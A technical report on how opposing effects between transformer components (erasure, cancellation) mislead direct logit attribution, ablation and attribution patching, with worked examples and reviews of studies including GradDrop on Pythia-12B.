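# Cancellation between components and the reliability of attribution methods

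## What attribution methods measure, and what cancellation is

Attribution methods divide the credit for a neural network's output among its parts. When a language model predicts the next word, an attribution method gives each part a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The parts may be attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, feed-forward (MLP) layers, which transform the information at a single position, or individual neurons inside those layers. Other methods credit training examples or features of the input. In this report, a component is any part of a network that receives its own number.

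Cancellation occurs when one component pushes the output one way and another pushes it back. Two components can then each receive large credit even though the pair changes the output very little. Cancellation can also lead a method that adds up all of a component's effects, direct and indirect, to give almost no credit to a component whose own output is large.

This matters because researchers use such scores to claim that particular parts of a model cause a behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that circuit discovery (the search for the small sub-network behind a behaviour), attribution and the evaluation of unlearning (attempts to remove a piece of knowledge from a model) all infer a component's contribution from the effect of deleting it. Researchers also use the scores to choose where to edit a model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference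 Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used them to find attention heads in which a user's instruction outweighed a conflicting system prompt, then strengthened the system prompt's share in those heads and weakened the user's. Compliance with the system prompt rose from under 18% to as much as 92% on the paper's role-conflict tests. This is decent evidence that the scores identify places where an edit works, which is a weaker claim than saying those heads caused the original failure.

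### The residual stream and the logit difference

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding. Every component then reads the running vector at its position and adds its own output to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The heads within a layer work in parallel and each adds its output separately, so the sum splits down to single heads:

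h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Here h is the final residual stream at the last position, e is the embedding and oᵢ is the output of component i.

Components only add to the residual stream, so whatever one component writes stays there unless a later one reads it and writes out its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. They conjectured that the purpose is "memory management", because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes room in the stream scarce. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) later documented a case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model, and called it erasure.

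To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product of h with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Researchers often follow the difference between two logits, one for the token of interest and one for a rival. If d is the first token's direction minus the second's, the logit difference is

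D = d · h = d · e + d · o₁ + d · o₂ + … + d · oₙ

so it is a sum over components too. Anything that raises both tokens equally drops out, which is usually what the researcher wants. The choice of rival does matter, though, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, warn that the measure may mean little when several continuations are plausible. Janiak and colleagues compare the model's own top two predictions. Ahmad and colleagues, who study true-or-false verdicts, subtract the average logit of one set of answer words from that of the other.

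Real models, however, rescale h before this last step by a factor σ that depends on the whole of h, so the contributions are not strictly independent. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds σ at its value from the ordinary run, which makes the sum exact again.

### Four ways of assigning credit

Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the terms of that sum at face value. The credit of component i on a prompt x is the part of its output that lies along d:

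DLA(i) = d · oᵢ(x) / σ

One ordinary run of the model is enough to compute every component's score. The calculation leaves out everything that later components do with oᵢ. Janiak and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that a direction written to the stream remains there to the end.

Ablation removes the component and reruns whatever comes after it. With D(x; oᵢ ← v) for the logit difference when the experimenter forces component i to output v,

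Ablation(i) = D(x) − D(x; oᵢ ← 0)

The replacement need not be zero. It can be the component's average output, or its output on some other text.

Activation patching uses a replacement from a chosen second prompt x′, often one that differs from x in a single name or fact:

Patching(i) = D(x) − D(x; oᵢ ← oᵢ(x′))

The two techniques overlap, since an ablation that takes its replacement from another text is a patch. The second prompt adds control over the comparison. If x and x′ differ only in a city's name, the patch measures how much the component's response to that name matters.

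Patching is expensive, because each component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, taking each position separately, when Chinchilla 70B (a 70-billion-parameter language model) processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching (AtP) replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate. It multiplies the change in the component's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which D would change if that output moved slightly:

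AtP(i) = (oᵢ(x) − oᵢ(x′)) · ∂D/∂oᵢ

with the gradient taken on the run for x. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. (Kramár and colleagues subtract in the other order; the signs here make a positive number mean that the component supports the prediction.)

The terms for comparing these methods come from causal inference. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when that component is altered and all the others are held at their ordinary values. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its ordinary output but the later components take the values they would have had after the alteration. The total effect is the change when the component is altered and all the later components respond. If σ is fixed, the logit difference is a sum, so the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. In a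 real model, the rescaling makes this only approximately true.

McGrath and colleagues show that ablation measures the total effect, and that DLA equals the direct effect of replacing the output with zero. For any other replacement, the direct effect differs from DLA by whatever the replacement writes along d. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes another way to measure the direct effect, which is to subtract the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and add the replacement there, where no later component can react.

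### Two heads that nearly cancel

Suppose attention head A writes +3.0 to a logit difference. A later head, C, reads A's output and writes −2.7, which is −0.9 times A's contribution. Everything else in the model adds +1.2 and does not interact with either head. The logit difference is 3.0 − 2.7 + 1.2 = 1.5, so the model gives the first token a higher probability than the second.

DLA attributes 3.0 to A, which is A's direct effect. If A were set to zero and C held at −2.7, the logit difference would be −2.7 + 1.2 = −1.5, a fall of 3.0, and the model would switch to the rival token. But removing A also removes C's input, so C's output drops to zero and the logit difference ends at 1.2, a fall of only 0.3. The indirect effect is the difference, 0.3 − 3.0 = −2.7.

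The gradient gives 0.3 as well. Raising A's contribution by one unit raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through C, so the net slope is 0.1, and 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3. The agreement depends on C responding linearly.

| Measurement | Head A | Head C | Everything else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 3.0 | −2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Ablation to zero | 0.3 | −2.7 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Gradient estimate of that ablation | 0.3 | −2.7 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

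The DLA scores add up to the actual output of 1.5. The ablation scores do not, because they count C's −2.7 twice, once in C's score and again in A's. The ablation scores for A and C also don't add up to the effect of removing both heads. They sum to −2.4, but removing both lowers the output by 0.3.

Activation patching would give yet another number for A, depending on the second prompt. If A writes 2.0 there, C writes −1.8 and the patch causes a drop of 0.1. If A writes −3.0, in favour of the rival token, C writes +2.7 and the patch causes a drop of 0.6. Ahmad and colleagues make this point more generally. They treat each ablation as a dose of varying strength, and that strength is left uncontrolled by the usual methods of replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another prompt.

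The example adapts a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, in which y = x + f(x) and f(x) = −x, so y is always zero. Here the cancellation is 90% instead of complete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation, by subtracting the ablation effect from the direct effect. This measure would give 2.7 units of repair here, even though C was already cancelling A's output before the ablation and simply stopped, rather than taking over A's function. Ahmad and colleagues propose that this loss of cancellation explains much of what looks like self-repair.

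### The cancellation ratio

A single number can express how much of this goes on. The cancellation ratio is the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of their signed sum:

R = (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|) / |c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ|

For the DLA scores above, the ratio is (3.0 + 2.7 + 1.2) / 1.5 = 6.9 / 1.5 = 4.6. A value of 1 means that every contribution has the same sign. The ratio grows without limit as the net output approaches zero, so a very large value may mean that the model is nearly undecided between two tokens.

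The cancellation ratio also depends on how finely we divide the model. If we treat A and C as one component, the contributions are 0.3 and 1.2, and the ratio is 1. If we instead split "everything else" into +5.2 and −4.0, the ratio rises to 9.9. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured this dependence in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They divided the contribution of each neuron in the first hidden layer both among its 128 connections to the next layer and among the 16,384 paths that run from it through the next two layers. Their method makes both sets of parts add up to the same total, so the ratios are comparable. The ratio for paths was roughly three times the ratio for connections, and three networks trained from different random starts gave nearly the same result.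 A cancellation ratio therefore means little unless the parts it covers are stated.

In language models the ratio can be large. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote the logit of the predicted token as a signed sum over individual neurons and attention channels. Across the models he studied, the contributions against that token were a median of seven times the net, which corresponds to a ratio of about 15. A single prediction appeared to rest on between three thousand and two hundred thousand components when he measured shares against the absolute total, but on dozens when he measured them against the net.

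The ratio doesn't show whether one of the opposing components depends on the other. Suppose C wrote −2.7 on every prompt, whether or not A was present. The DLA scores and the ratio of 4.6 would stay the same, but removing A would now reduce the output by the full 3.0. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases.

### Two senses of "misled"

DLA's 3.0 and ablation's 0.3 are both correct, because they measure different things about head A. Someone who says that cancellation "misled" an attribution method may mean one of two things.

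One is misreading, where the number is right but the conclusion needs a different quantity. An analyst who sees DLA's 3.0 and concludes that the model would lose 3.0 without A is wrong by a factor of ten. It is equally wrong to conclude from ablation's 0.3 that A writes almost nothing in favour of the token. McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of factual prompts. They had expected ablation effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer might also break whatever depends on it. Instead, the measures disagreed in most layers, leaving much room for such mistakes, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

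The other is misestimation, where the analyst has chosen the right quantity but the method computes it badly. AtP approximates activation patching, so its estimates can be checked against a true value. Suppose C's response to A is slightly curved, with a slope of −1.0 at the point where the model operates but an average slope of −0.9 over the whole range from zero to 3.0. Removing A still lowers the output by 0.3. The gradient estimate is (1 − 1.0) × 3.0 = 0, so an error of about a tenth in one slope has reduced the score from 0.3 to 0.

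An analyst can tell them apart by asking whether unlimited computing power would change the number. If it would, the problem is misestimation, and a better approximation or an actual patching run will fix it. If not, more precision won't help, and the analyst has to measure another effect or make a different claim.

Which label applies depends on both the method and what the analyst set out to measure. DLA's 3.0 is exact as a direct effect, but it is a bad estimate of the ablation effect of 0.3 if the analyst uses DLA as a quick substitute for ablation. Kramár and colleagues score AtP against activation patching, so they do not count a component as a miss when later components offset its large direct effect. They acknowledge that one could see such components as additional false negatives. One reason they give for not making the direct effect the universal standard is that it is zero for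 any component that affects the output only through other components, including everything at earlier positions in the text. For example, if another head had supplied A with the information it writes, but had itself written nothing along d, DLA would score that head at zero.

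## How erased outputs mislead direct logit attribution

DLA assumes that an output stays in the residual stream, but Elhage and colleagues conjecture that some components clear space there for others. They base this on how crowded the stream is, and the crowding is severe in deep models. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

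Crowding makes deletion useful, but it doesn't show that deletion happens. Hints that it does came from the weights. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write back roughly the negative of the direction they detect in the stream. Some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and return much of what they read there with its sign reversed. Elhage and colleagues added that such parts might delete information only under certain conditions. The weights also don't show how often a component receives the input that would make it delete something, so researchers had to observe a model processing text to find out.

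### A head whose output disappears

Janiak and colleagues studied erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model whose residual stream has only 512 dimensions. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, four fifths of them web text and the rest Python code. They define erasure as a process in which a writing component adds its output to the residual stream, other components use that output, and an erasing component then removes it.

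To measure how much of an output is still present, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ||b||²

Here b is the output of the writing component and a is the vector in which we look for it. The ratio is 1 if a contains b in full, 0 if a contains nothing along b, and −1 if a is the exact negative of b. Take b = (2, 0) and a = (−1.8, 3). The ratio is −3.6/4 = −0.9, so a removes 90% of b while also writing something unrelated in the other dimension. The ratios of several components add up to the ratio of their sum, which makes it possible to divide a removal among the heads responsible. (The paper's description of its search for erasing components swaps a and b, but its results are shares of the writer's output, which fits the order used here.)

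The researchers computed the ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the training data. The most striking case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, both counted from zero). The ratio between the stream and L0H2's output was about 0 before layer 0, about 1 once the head had written, and still close to 1 throughout layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median ratio was 0.12.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. In the middle half of cases, they removed between 70.0% and 112.8%, so they often removed more than L0H2 had written.

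The six heads could write the opposite of L0H2's output without responding to it. To test whether they respond, Janiak and colleagues cut the path from L0H2 to the heads' values. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it takes from them. The researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the residual stream only where the erasing heads compute their values, so the heads attended to the same positions as before and every other component still received that output. With the path cut, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after layer 2's attention heads, compared with 0.12 normally. They estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path.

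That is strong evidence of a causal link, because the intervention was narrow and the effect was large. It is much weaker evidence about purpose, because the experiments don't identify which components used L0H2's output before layer 2 removed it, or whether anything used the space afterwards. They confirm that a component can read another's output and write its negative, but "memory management" is still a conjecture about why a model would learn to do so. The ratio fell further after layer 2, which suggests to the authors that later layers also help erase the output.

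### What erasure does to the scores

The next experiment measured the effect on DLA. The researchers scored the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples of training text. Because the six erasing heads also have other functions that would affect their scores, the researchers ran those heads with and without L0H2's output in the residual stream and scored only the difference between their outputs.

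The scores of L0H2 and the six erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. The line of best fit had a slope of −0.613, so for every 1.0 that L0H2 seemed to add to the logit difference, the erasing heads subtracted about 0.61 on average.

The 61% is lower than the 90.7% above partly because the two measure different things. The 90.7% is the share of L0H2's whole output vector that the heads remove, and it counts everything they write along that vector. The 61% comes from the slope, which counts only the part of their output that responds to L0H2, and only along the direction that separates two particular tokens. The slope is also an average over positions with considerable scatter. The correlation is −0.702, so L0H2's score accounts for about half of the variance in the erasers' scores.

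Erasure shrinks the sum of the writing component's score and the erasers' scores, but not the writing component's own score. That score depends on the output of L0H2, which is in layer 0, so layer 2 can't change it. (Layer 2 can change the scaling factor σ, but σ rescales every component's score alike.) Janiak and colleagues write that erasure will diminish the writing component's contribution "as measured by DLA", which can't be right if taken literally.

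In a ranking of heads by DLA, L0H2 keeps its full score. The offsetting amount is spread over six heads, averaging about a tenth of L0H2's score each, and is mixed with whatever else those heads write. An analyst who looks at the top of the ranking will therefore tend to notice L0H2 and overlook the heads that erase its output. The error is to mistake L0H2's direct effect for the total that L0H2 and everything that responds to it add to the prediction.

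### Four prompts with a misleading score

Janiak and colleagues then tried to construct cases in which DLA would mislead. They searched for tokens whose logit directions consistently line up with L0H2's output, chose four, and for each wrote a prompt on which the model ranks that token first.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
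| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in `def` | `__` | `get` | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 receives a substantial DLA score on all four prompts. The researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 random samples, and scored the same pair of tokens again. The head's score hardly changed on any of the prompts. It should have dropped if the head were working out the answer from the prompt, for example by recognising that "top or on the" calls for "bottom".

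As a control, they repeated the replacement on four other heads, choosing for each prompt the head that DLA ranked highest. Those heads' scores changed severely, which shows that the replacement destroys the information a head would need.

The paper concludes that L0H2 "does not directly contribute" to these predictions. Whether that is true depends on what "contribute" means. L0H2 still has a direct effect, which its DLA score measures. But the experiment rules out that L0H2 used the words of the prompt to favour the token on these prompts, and for most analysts that is the more important question.

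It is less clear that the experiment has much to do with erasure. This is an inference from the design, not something the paper reports. When its input is replaced, a head will keep its DLA score if it writes the same vector on every text and lose it if its output depends on the prompt, whether or not later heads erase what it writes. Suppose that head A in the earlier two-head example writes its 3.0 only when the prompt calls for the token. Its score would collapse under replacement, as the scores of the four comparison heads did, so A would pass the test even though head C cancels nine tenths of what A writes.

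The replacement test therefore detects constant output, which is one of two problems with L0H2. The four prompts show that L0H2's output along these token directions barely depends on the text, and the projection ratios show that layer 2 then removes most of that output. The researchers picked the tokens because they lined up with L0H2's output, so the prompts show that the mistake is possible but not how often an ordinary analysis would make it.

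### Whether subtracting the mean would help

If a constant output is to blame, there is a cheap repair to consider. Let ō be a component's average output over many texts. Its DLA score then splits in two:

DLA(i) = d · ōᵢ / σ + d · (oᵢ(x) − ōᵢ) / σ

The first term is what the component writes on average across texts, and the second is what it adds because of this prompt. An analyst could report only the second term, the centred score, which equals the direct effect of replacing the component's output with its average. Janiak and colleagues don't report centred scores, so the rest of this argument is inference.

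On the four prompts, centring should bring L0H2's score close to zero, since 300 unrelated texts gave nearly the same value as the prompt. But those texts were the same length as the prompt, so the final token was always at the same position, and the experiment could not have shown whether L0H2's output depends on position. If it does, centring with an average over all positions would leave part of the problem in place. Averaging over the same position in many texts would be safer.

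Centring wouldn't remove cancellation in general, though. Suppose a writing component adds 2.0 + v to the logit difference, where v varies with the prompt and averages zero, and the erasing heads add −0.9 times that amount. The centred scores are v and −0.9v, which sum to 0.1v, so the writing component's centred score overstates the pair's combined centred effect by a factor of ten. The overstatement is small in absolute terms if v is rarely larger than 0.1, but large if v is often as large as 2.0.

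We can't tell from the correlation of −0.702 which of these cases L0H2 is closer to. The top two tokens vary by position, which changes the direction d, so even a constant output would get different DLA scores at different positions. The scores of a fixed output and a fixed negative copy of it would have a correlation of exactly −1. Recomputing the correlation from centred outputs would show whether the heads in layer 2 also remove the part that depends on the prompt.

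The six heads may mostly remove the constant part of L0H2's output. A head writes at one position what it has read at the positions it attends to. Unless it attends mainly to its own position, it can cancel only what L0H2 writes in much the same form at its own position and at those it attends to. I suspect centring therefore fixes most of the problem for L0H2, but this depends on where the six heads attend.

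Centred scores add up to the gap between this prompt's logit difference and the one the average stream would give, rather than to the logit difference itself. Centring also removes constant outputs, which can be a real part of the explanation. For example, a model might favour common words in every context, and this preference helps to produce the prediction if no later component erases it. Centred scores are therefore best suited to explaining why the model predicts this token more strongly here than it would on an average text.

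Janiak and colleagues' advice has a similar effect. They recommend testing across varied prompts, particularly prompts with different correct completions, because averaging can cancel spurious scores. Suppose "bottom" is correct on half of the prompts and "top" on the other half, and the analyst always subtracts the wrong word's logit from the correct one's. The direction d then changes sign between the halves. A constant output scores +c on one half and −c on the other, which averages to zero, while a head that promotes the correct word scores positively on both. If "bottom" were correct on every prompt, the constant output would still average +c.

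Neither averaging nor centring handles the case where later heads erase a head's useful, prompt-dependent output. The paper's other recommendation, to use activation patching alongside DLA, applies here because patching includes the response of the erasing heads.

### How far the finding extends

Janiak and colleagues (BlackboxNLP workshop, November 2024) studied one head, L0H2, in one model, GELU-4L, and say that others need to find out how far the result generalises. L0H2 was also the most striking case among all the components they examined, so it is weak evidence of how common erasure is, even within GELU-4L.

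Oskin, in a single-author preprint, instead added vectors to the residual stream himself. His main model has the twelve-layer architecture of GPT-2 small. He added a vector at 10% of positions, with a norm one tenth of the stream's typical norm at that depth. He then compared the final stream with and without the addition and measured "survival", the cosine similarity between the resulting change and the added vector.

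Survival depended most on depth. It was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, depending on the kind of direction, for those added before layer 11, the last layer. Early additions also spread more to other positions. For additions at layer 0, the change at positions where he had added nothing was 0.40 times as large as at the positions he had altered, compared with 0.04 times at layer 11.

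Cosine measures only direction, so a value of 0.11 doesn't mean that the model erased 89% of the added vector w. If w is still there in full and later layers react by writing a vector nine times as long at right angles to it, the cosine is 1/√82, or 0.11, although nothing has been erased. If later layers instead remove 90% of w and do nothing else, the remaining 0.1w points in the same direction as w, so the cosine is 1. The projection ratio is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

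Oskin describes early additions as buried under what follows. When he added a vector before layer 3, its alignment with the resulting change fell from 0.89 one layer later to 0.25 nine layers later, as the model's response grew. Random directions, which no component had learned to read, survived best at every depth. His results are a good reason to doubt that an early output reaches the end without changing what later components do, but they don't show how much of it those components subtract. He also chose the vectors he added, and a model may have learned to remove the outputs of particular heads but not unfamiliar directions.

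Measurements on larger models come closer to showing erasure, though they don't follow individual components. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used ten grade-school maths problems to compare the output of each attention and MLP layer in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream it is added to. A negative cosine means that the layer's output points partly against the stream. Cosines were mostly positive near the start, then tended to be negative for the rest of the first half. The sign switched sharply around the middle of the network, and later layers reinforced the stream.

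Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same measure to twelve models from the Qwen-2.5 family and its reasoning-trained variants, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the depth at which the average cosine turned positive on three sets of tasks. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and task set, this happened between 56% and 75% of the way through the network. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter maths model on one set of tasks, at 43%. Across this range of sizes, the erasing phase therefore usually runs somewhat past the halfway point in these models.

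These cosines show the direction of a layer's output but not how much the layer removes. A layer with a cosine of −0.3 and an output one fifth as long as the stream removes only 6% of the stream's length along the stream's own direction. Csordás and colleagues also point out that the measure can't show new features that a layer writes while it erases old ones. More importantly for DLA, the cosine compares the layer's output with the whole stream, so a layer could remove one head's output almost completely and still have a cosine near zero if that output was a small part of the total.

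*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) followed up on the earlier suggestion about MLP neurons whose input and output weights oppose each other. It computed the cosine between the two sets of weights for the neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In every model, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. On this measure, neurons in the early-middle layers mostly reinforce what they detect, and those in later layers tend to remove it. This seems at first to contradict the activation measurements, which show roughly the reverse.

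The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference, since both Hu and colleagues and Gerstner and Schütze included 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models. The two methods measure different things. The weight measure counts every neuron equally, however rarely it fires, and compares its output only with the direction that neuron reads. Each neuron in a layer could therefore reinforce a small feature while their combined output points against the stream as a whole. The weight measure also leaves out attention heads, and all six erasing components that Janiak's team identified in layer 2 of GELU-4L are attention heads.

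None of the work on larger models isolates one component's output and cuts the path to the components that remove it. The results make it likely that components commonly write against the residual stream in models well beyond GELU-4L. But an analyst can't use those results to decide how far to discount the DLA score of an early head in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the only way to find out for a given head is to run the intervention.

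## Why gradient estimates fail when opposing effects nearly cancel

Running that intervention on every component takes a lot of compute, so analysts often use attribution patching (AtP) to decide which components to test. AtP's gradient includes the response of later layers, so the method accounts for erasure and is meant to estimate the total effect.

When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a modest error in either one can be much larger than the total effect, as in the two-head example.

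Kramár and colleagues worry mainly about errors that make the estimate too small. In their workflow, the analyst ranks all components by the absolute value of AtP and then runs activation patching on the top ones. An inflated score leads to one unnecessary run, which reveals the true effect. But a component whose score is wrongly close to zero ranks near the bottom, so the analyst never tests it.

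### Attribution patching as the first term of a series

Let δ = oᵢ(x) − oᵢ(x′) be the difference between component i's outputs on the two prompts. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference D with respect to that output, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, both taken on the run for x. Patching moves the output from oᵢ(x) to oᵢ(x) − δ, and a Taylor expansion around oᵢ(x) gives

D(x; oᵢ ← oᵢ(x′)) = D(x) − g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

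Subtracting this from D(x) gives the patching effect:

Patching(i) = g · δ − ½ δᵀHδ − remainder

AtP keeps only g · δ, which is exact if D changes linearly as the output moves from one value to the other. Otherwise, the largest omitted term is usually ½ δᵀHδ, which measures how much the gradient changes along the way. The remainder shrinks with the cube of δ's length, so it matters most for large patches.

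### The gradient as a sum over paths

To see where the gradient comes from, write hₖ for the residual stream after layer k and fₖ for what layer k adds to it:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

A small change u in the stream before layer k becomes (I + Jₖ)u after it. The identity matrix I carries the change past the layer untouched, and Jₖ, the matrix of fₖ's derivatives, is the layer's response. For a component in layer m of an L-layer model, with d as a row vector that includes the fixed scaling factor,

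g = d (I + J_L) (I + J_L₋₁) … (I + Jₘ₊₁)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every way of skipping some layers and passing through others. If only layers 4 and 5 remain, for example,

g = d + dJ₄ + dJ₅ + dJ₅J₄

The first term is the direct path, which skips every later layer. The others pass through layer 4, layer 5 or both. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so a component in layer 1 has 16 paths to the output of a five-layer model and more than 500 trillion to the output of a 50-layer model.

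Multiplying each term by δ splits the AtP estimate in the same way. The direct path alone gives the direct effect. If layer 4 removes 90% of what the component wrote, then dJ₄ · δ is −0.9 times the direct effect, and AtP adds it to the other terms.

The gradient estimate for the direct path is usually close, because that path is linear apart from the final rescaling. Every other path goes through at least one attention or MLP layer, whose response to a large change can differ from its response to a tiny one. Most of the error is therefore in the estimate of the indirect effect, and nothing in the direct effect offsets it.

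### How a 10% error hides a component

Suppose a component in layer 1 of a five-layer model has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 through layer 3, so its true total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates layer 3's response by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −9.9. Attribution patching (AtP) then estimates the total effect as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

If ε is the relative error in the indirect effect and the direct effect is accurate, then

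relative error in the total = ε × |indirect effect| / |total effect|

If a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. A gradient estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, so the error in the total is 0.1 × 9 / 1, or 90%. An estimate that understates the indirect effect by 10% gives −8.1 and a total of 1.9. This total is just as far from the truth, but it moves the component up the ranking, where a patching run will correct it. A component with an indirect effect of −9 and no direct effect would score −9.9 under the same 10% overestimate, and no analyst would overlook it.

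Kramár and colleagues distinguish cancellation from a second cause of missed components, attention saturation, in which an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient at the starting point almost vanishes. The estimate is then small even if there is only one path and nothing to cancel. Removing paths can't fix saturation, so they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

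### GradDrop

For cancellation, they propose GradDrop, which repeats the AtP calculation once for each layer in the model. On each repetition it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its ordinary value while all the others respond, and it deletes every path that passes through the layer. If AtPₗ(i) is the estimate with layer l removed, then

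GradDrop(i) = (|AtP₁(i)| + |AtP₂(i)| + … + |AtP_L(i)|) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps its original score.

In the five-layer example, the estimates are as follows.

| Layer removed | Paths that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |
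| 3 | Direct only | 10 |
| 4 | Direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Direct, and through layer 3 | 0.1 |

GradDrop gives (0 + 10 + 3 × 0.1) / 4, or about 2.6. That overstates the true effect of 1, but it is 26 times the AtP score. The component is therefore much more likely to reach the top of the ranking, where activation patching will measure its effect properly.

The size of a GradDrop score means little by itself. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score (10 + 34 × 0.1) / 35, or about 0.38, because a single large estimate counts for less among 36. A component in the five-layer model with a true effect of 1 that acts only through layer 3 would score 0.75. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the methods rank components but gave no evidence on whether the magnitudes are accurate.

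GradDrop also can't distinguish a misestimated total effect from one that really is small. If layer 3's true response were −9.9, the component's true effect would be 0.1, but its GradDrop score would still be 2.6. An analyst interested only in total effects would do one unnecessary patching run. The score could help an analyst who also wants to find components whose large direct effects are offset later, which Kramár and colleagues mention as a likely side benefit.

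GradDrop can still fail when the opposing effects pass through the same layer. Suppose one head in layer 3 turns the component's output into an effect of +10, another turns it into −9, and the component has no direct effect. With a 10% error in the negative part, AtP again gives 0.1. Removing layer 3 removes both heads and gives zero, so GradDrop's score is 3 × 0.1 / 4, or 0.075, lower than AtP's. Removing individual heads would separate the two effects but would need many more backward passes.

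### The evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of the language model Pythia-12B. The model had to name the country that Barcelona is in, and a second prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. They compared each neuron's AtP rank with its rank under activation patching. Among the neurons that AtP had missed, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of those with the largest effects.

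To check whether cancellation was responsible, they computed the direct effect ratio, the size of a component's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one. The three neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with a direct effect and 0 among all components.

For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must be 11.2 or 13.2 times the size of the total, depending on the total's sign. An error of 8% or 9% in the indirect effect could therefore bring the estimated total to zero. It would take an error of 16% to 23% for the neuron at 5.35, and at least 56% at the median ratio of 0.77. Ordinary approximation errors could therefore hide two of the three neurons.

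The paper describes all three ratios as high, which is wrong for the one that is 0. A neuron at an earlier position in the text has no direct path to the prediction, so its ratio is always 0. GradDrop can still recover such a neuron if indirect paths through different layers cancel each other, but the direct effect ratio can't show whether they did. The direct evidence for cancellation therefore comes from two neurons on one pair of prompts, which shows that the problem occurs in a real model but not how often. For the same model's attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from the fix for saturation.

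GradDrop adds L backward passes to AtP, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results, but no forward passes. This is little computation compared with patching billions of neurons, but it doesn't help when AtP has missed no important components.

Kramár and colleagues ran the methods on 120 prompt pairs where the model had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, and on 100 where it had to choose between "a" and "an". They found that the cancellation failure depends on the particular pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop.

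Averaging over prompts can reveal an effect that cancellation hides on one of them. Suppose the worked example had a second prompt, on which the direct effect is 12 instead of 10, while layer 3 still writes −9 and the gradient still gives −9.9. AtP estimates 2.1 for this prompt, and the true effect is 3. Over the two prompts, the average estimate is 1.1 and the true average is 2, so the estimate is too low but no longer close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for a single pair of prompts and leave it out of their recommendations for larger sets.

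### Estimating the missing curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start instead from the largest term that AtP omits. They define a reliability score as the size of that term relative to the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |AtP(i)|)

The estimate is probably sound if the score is near 0 and the remainder is small. When the score is near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could roughly double it or cancel it.

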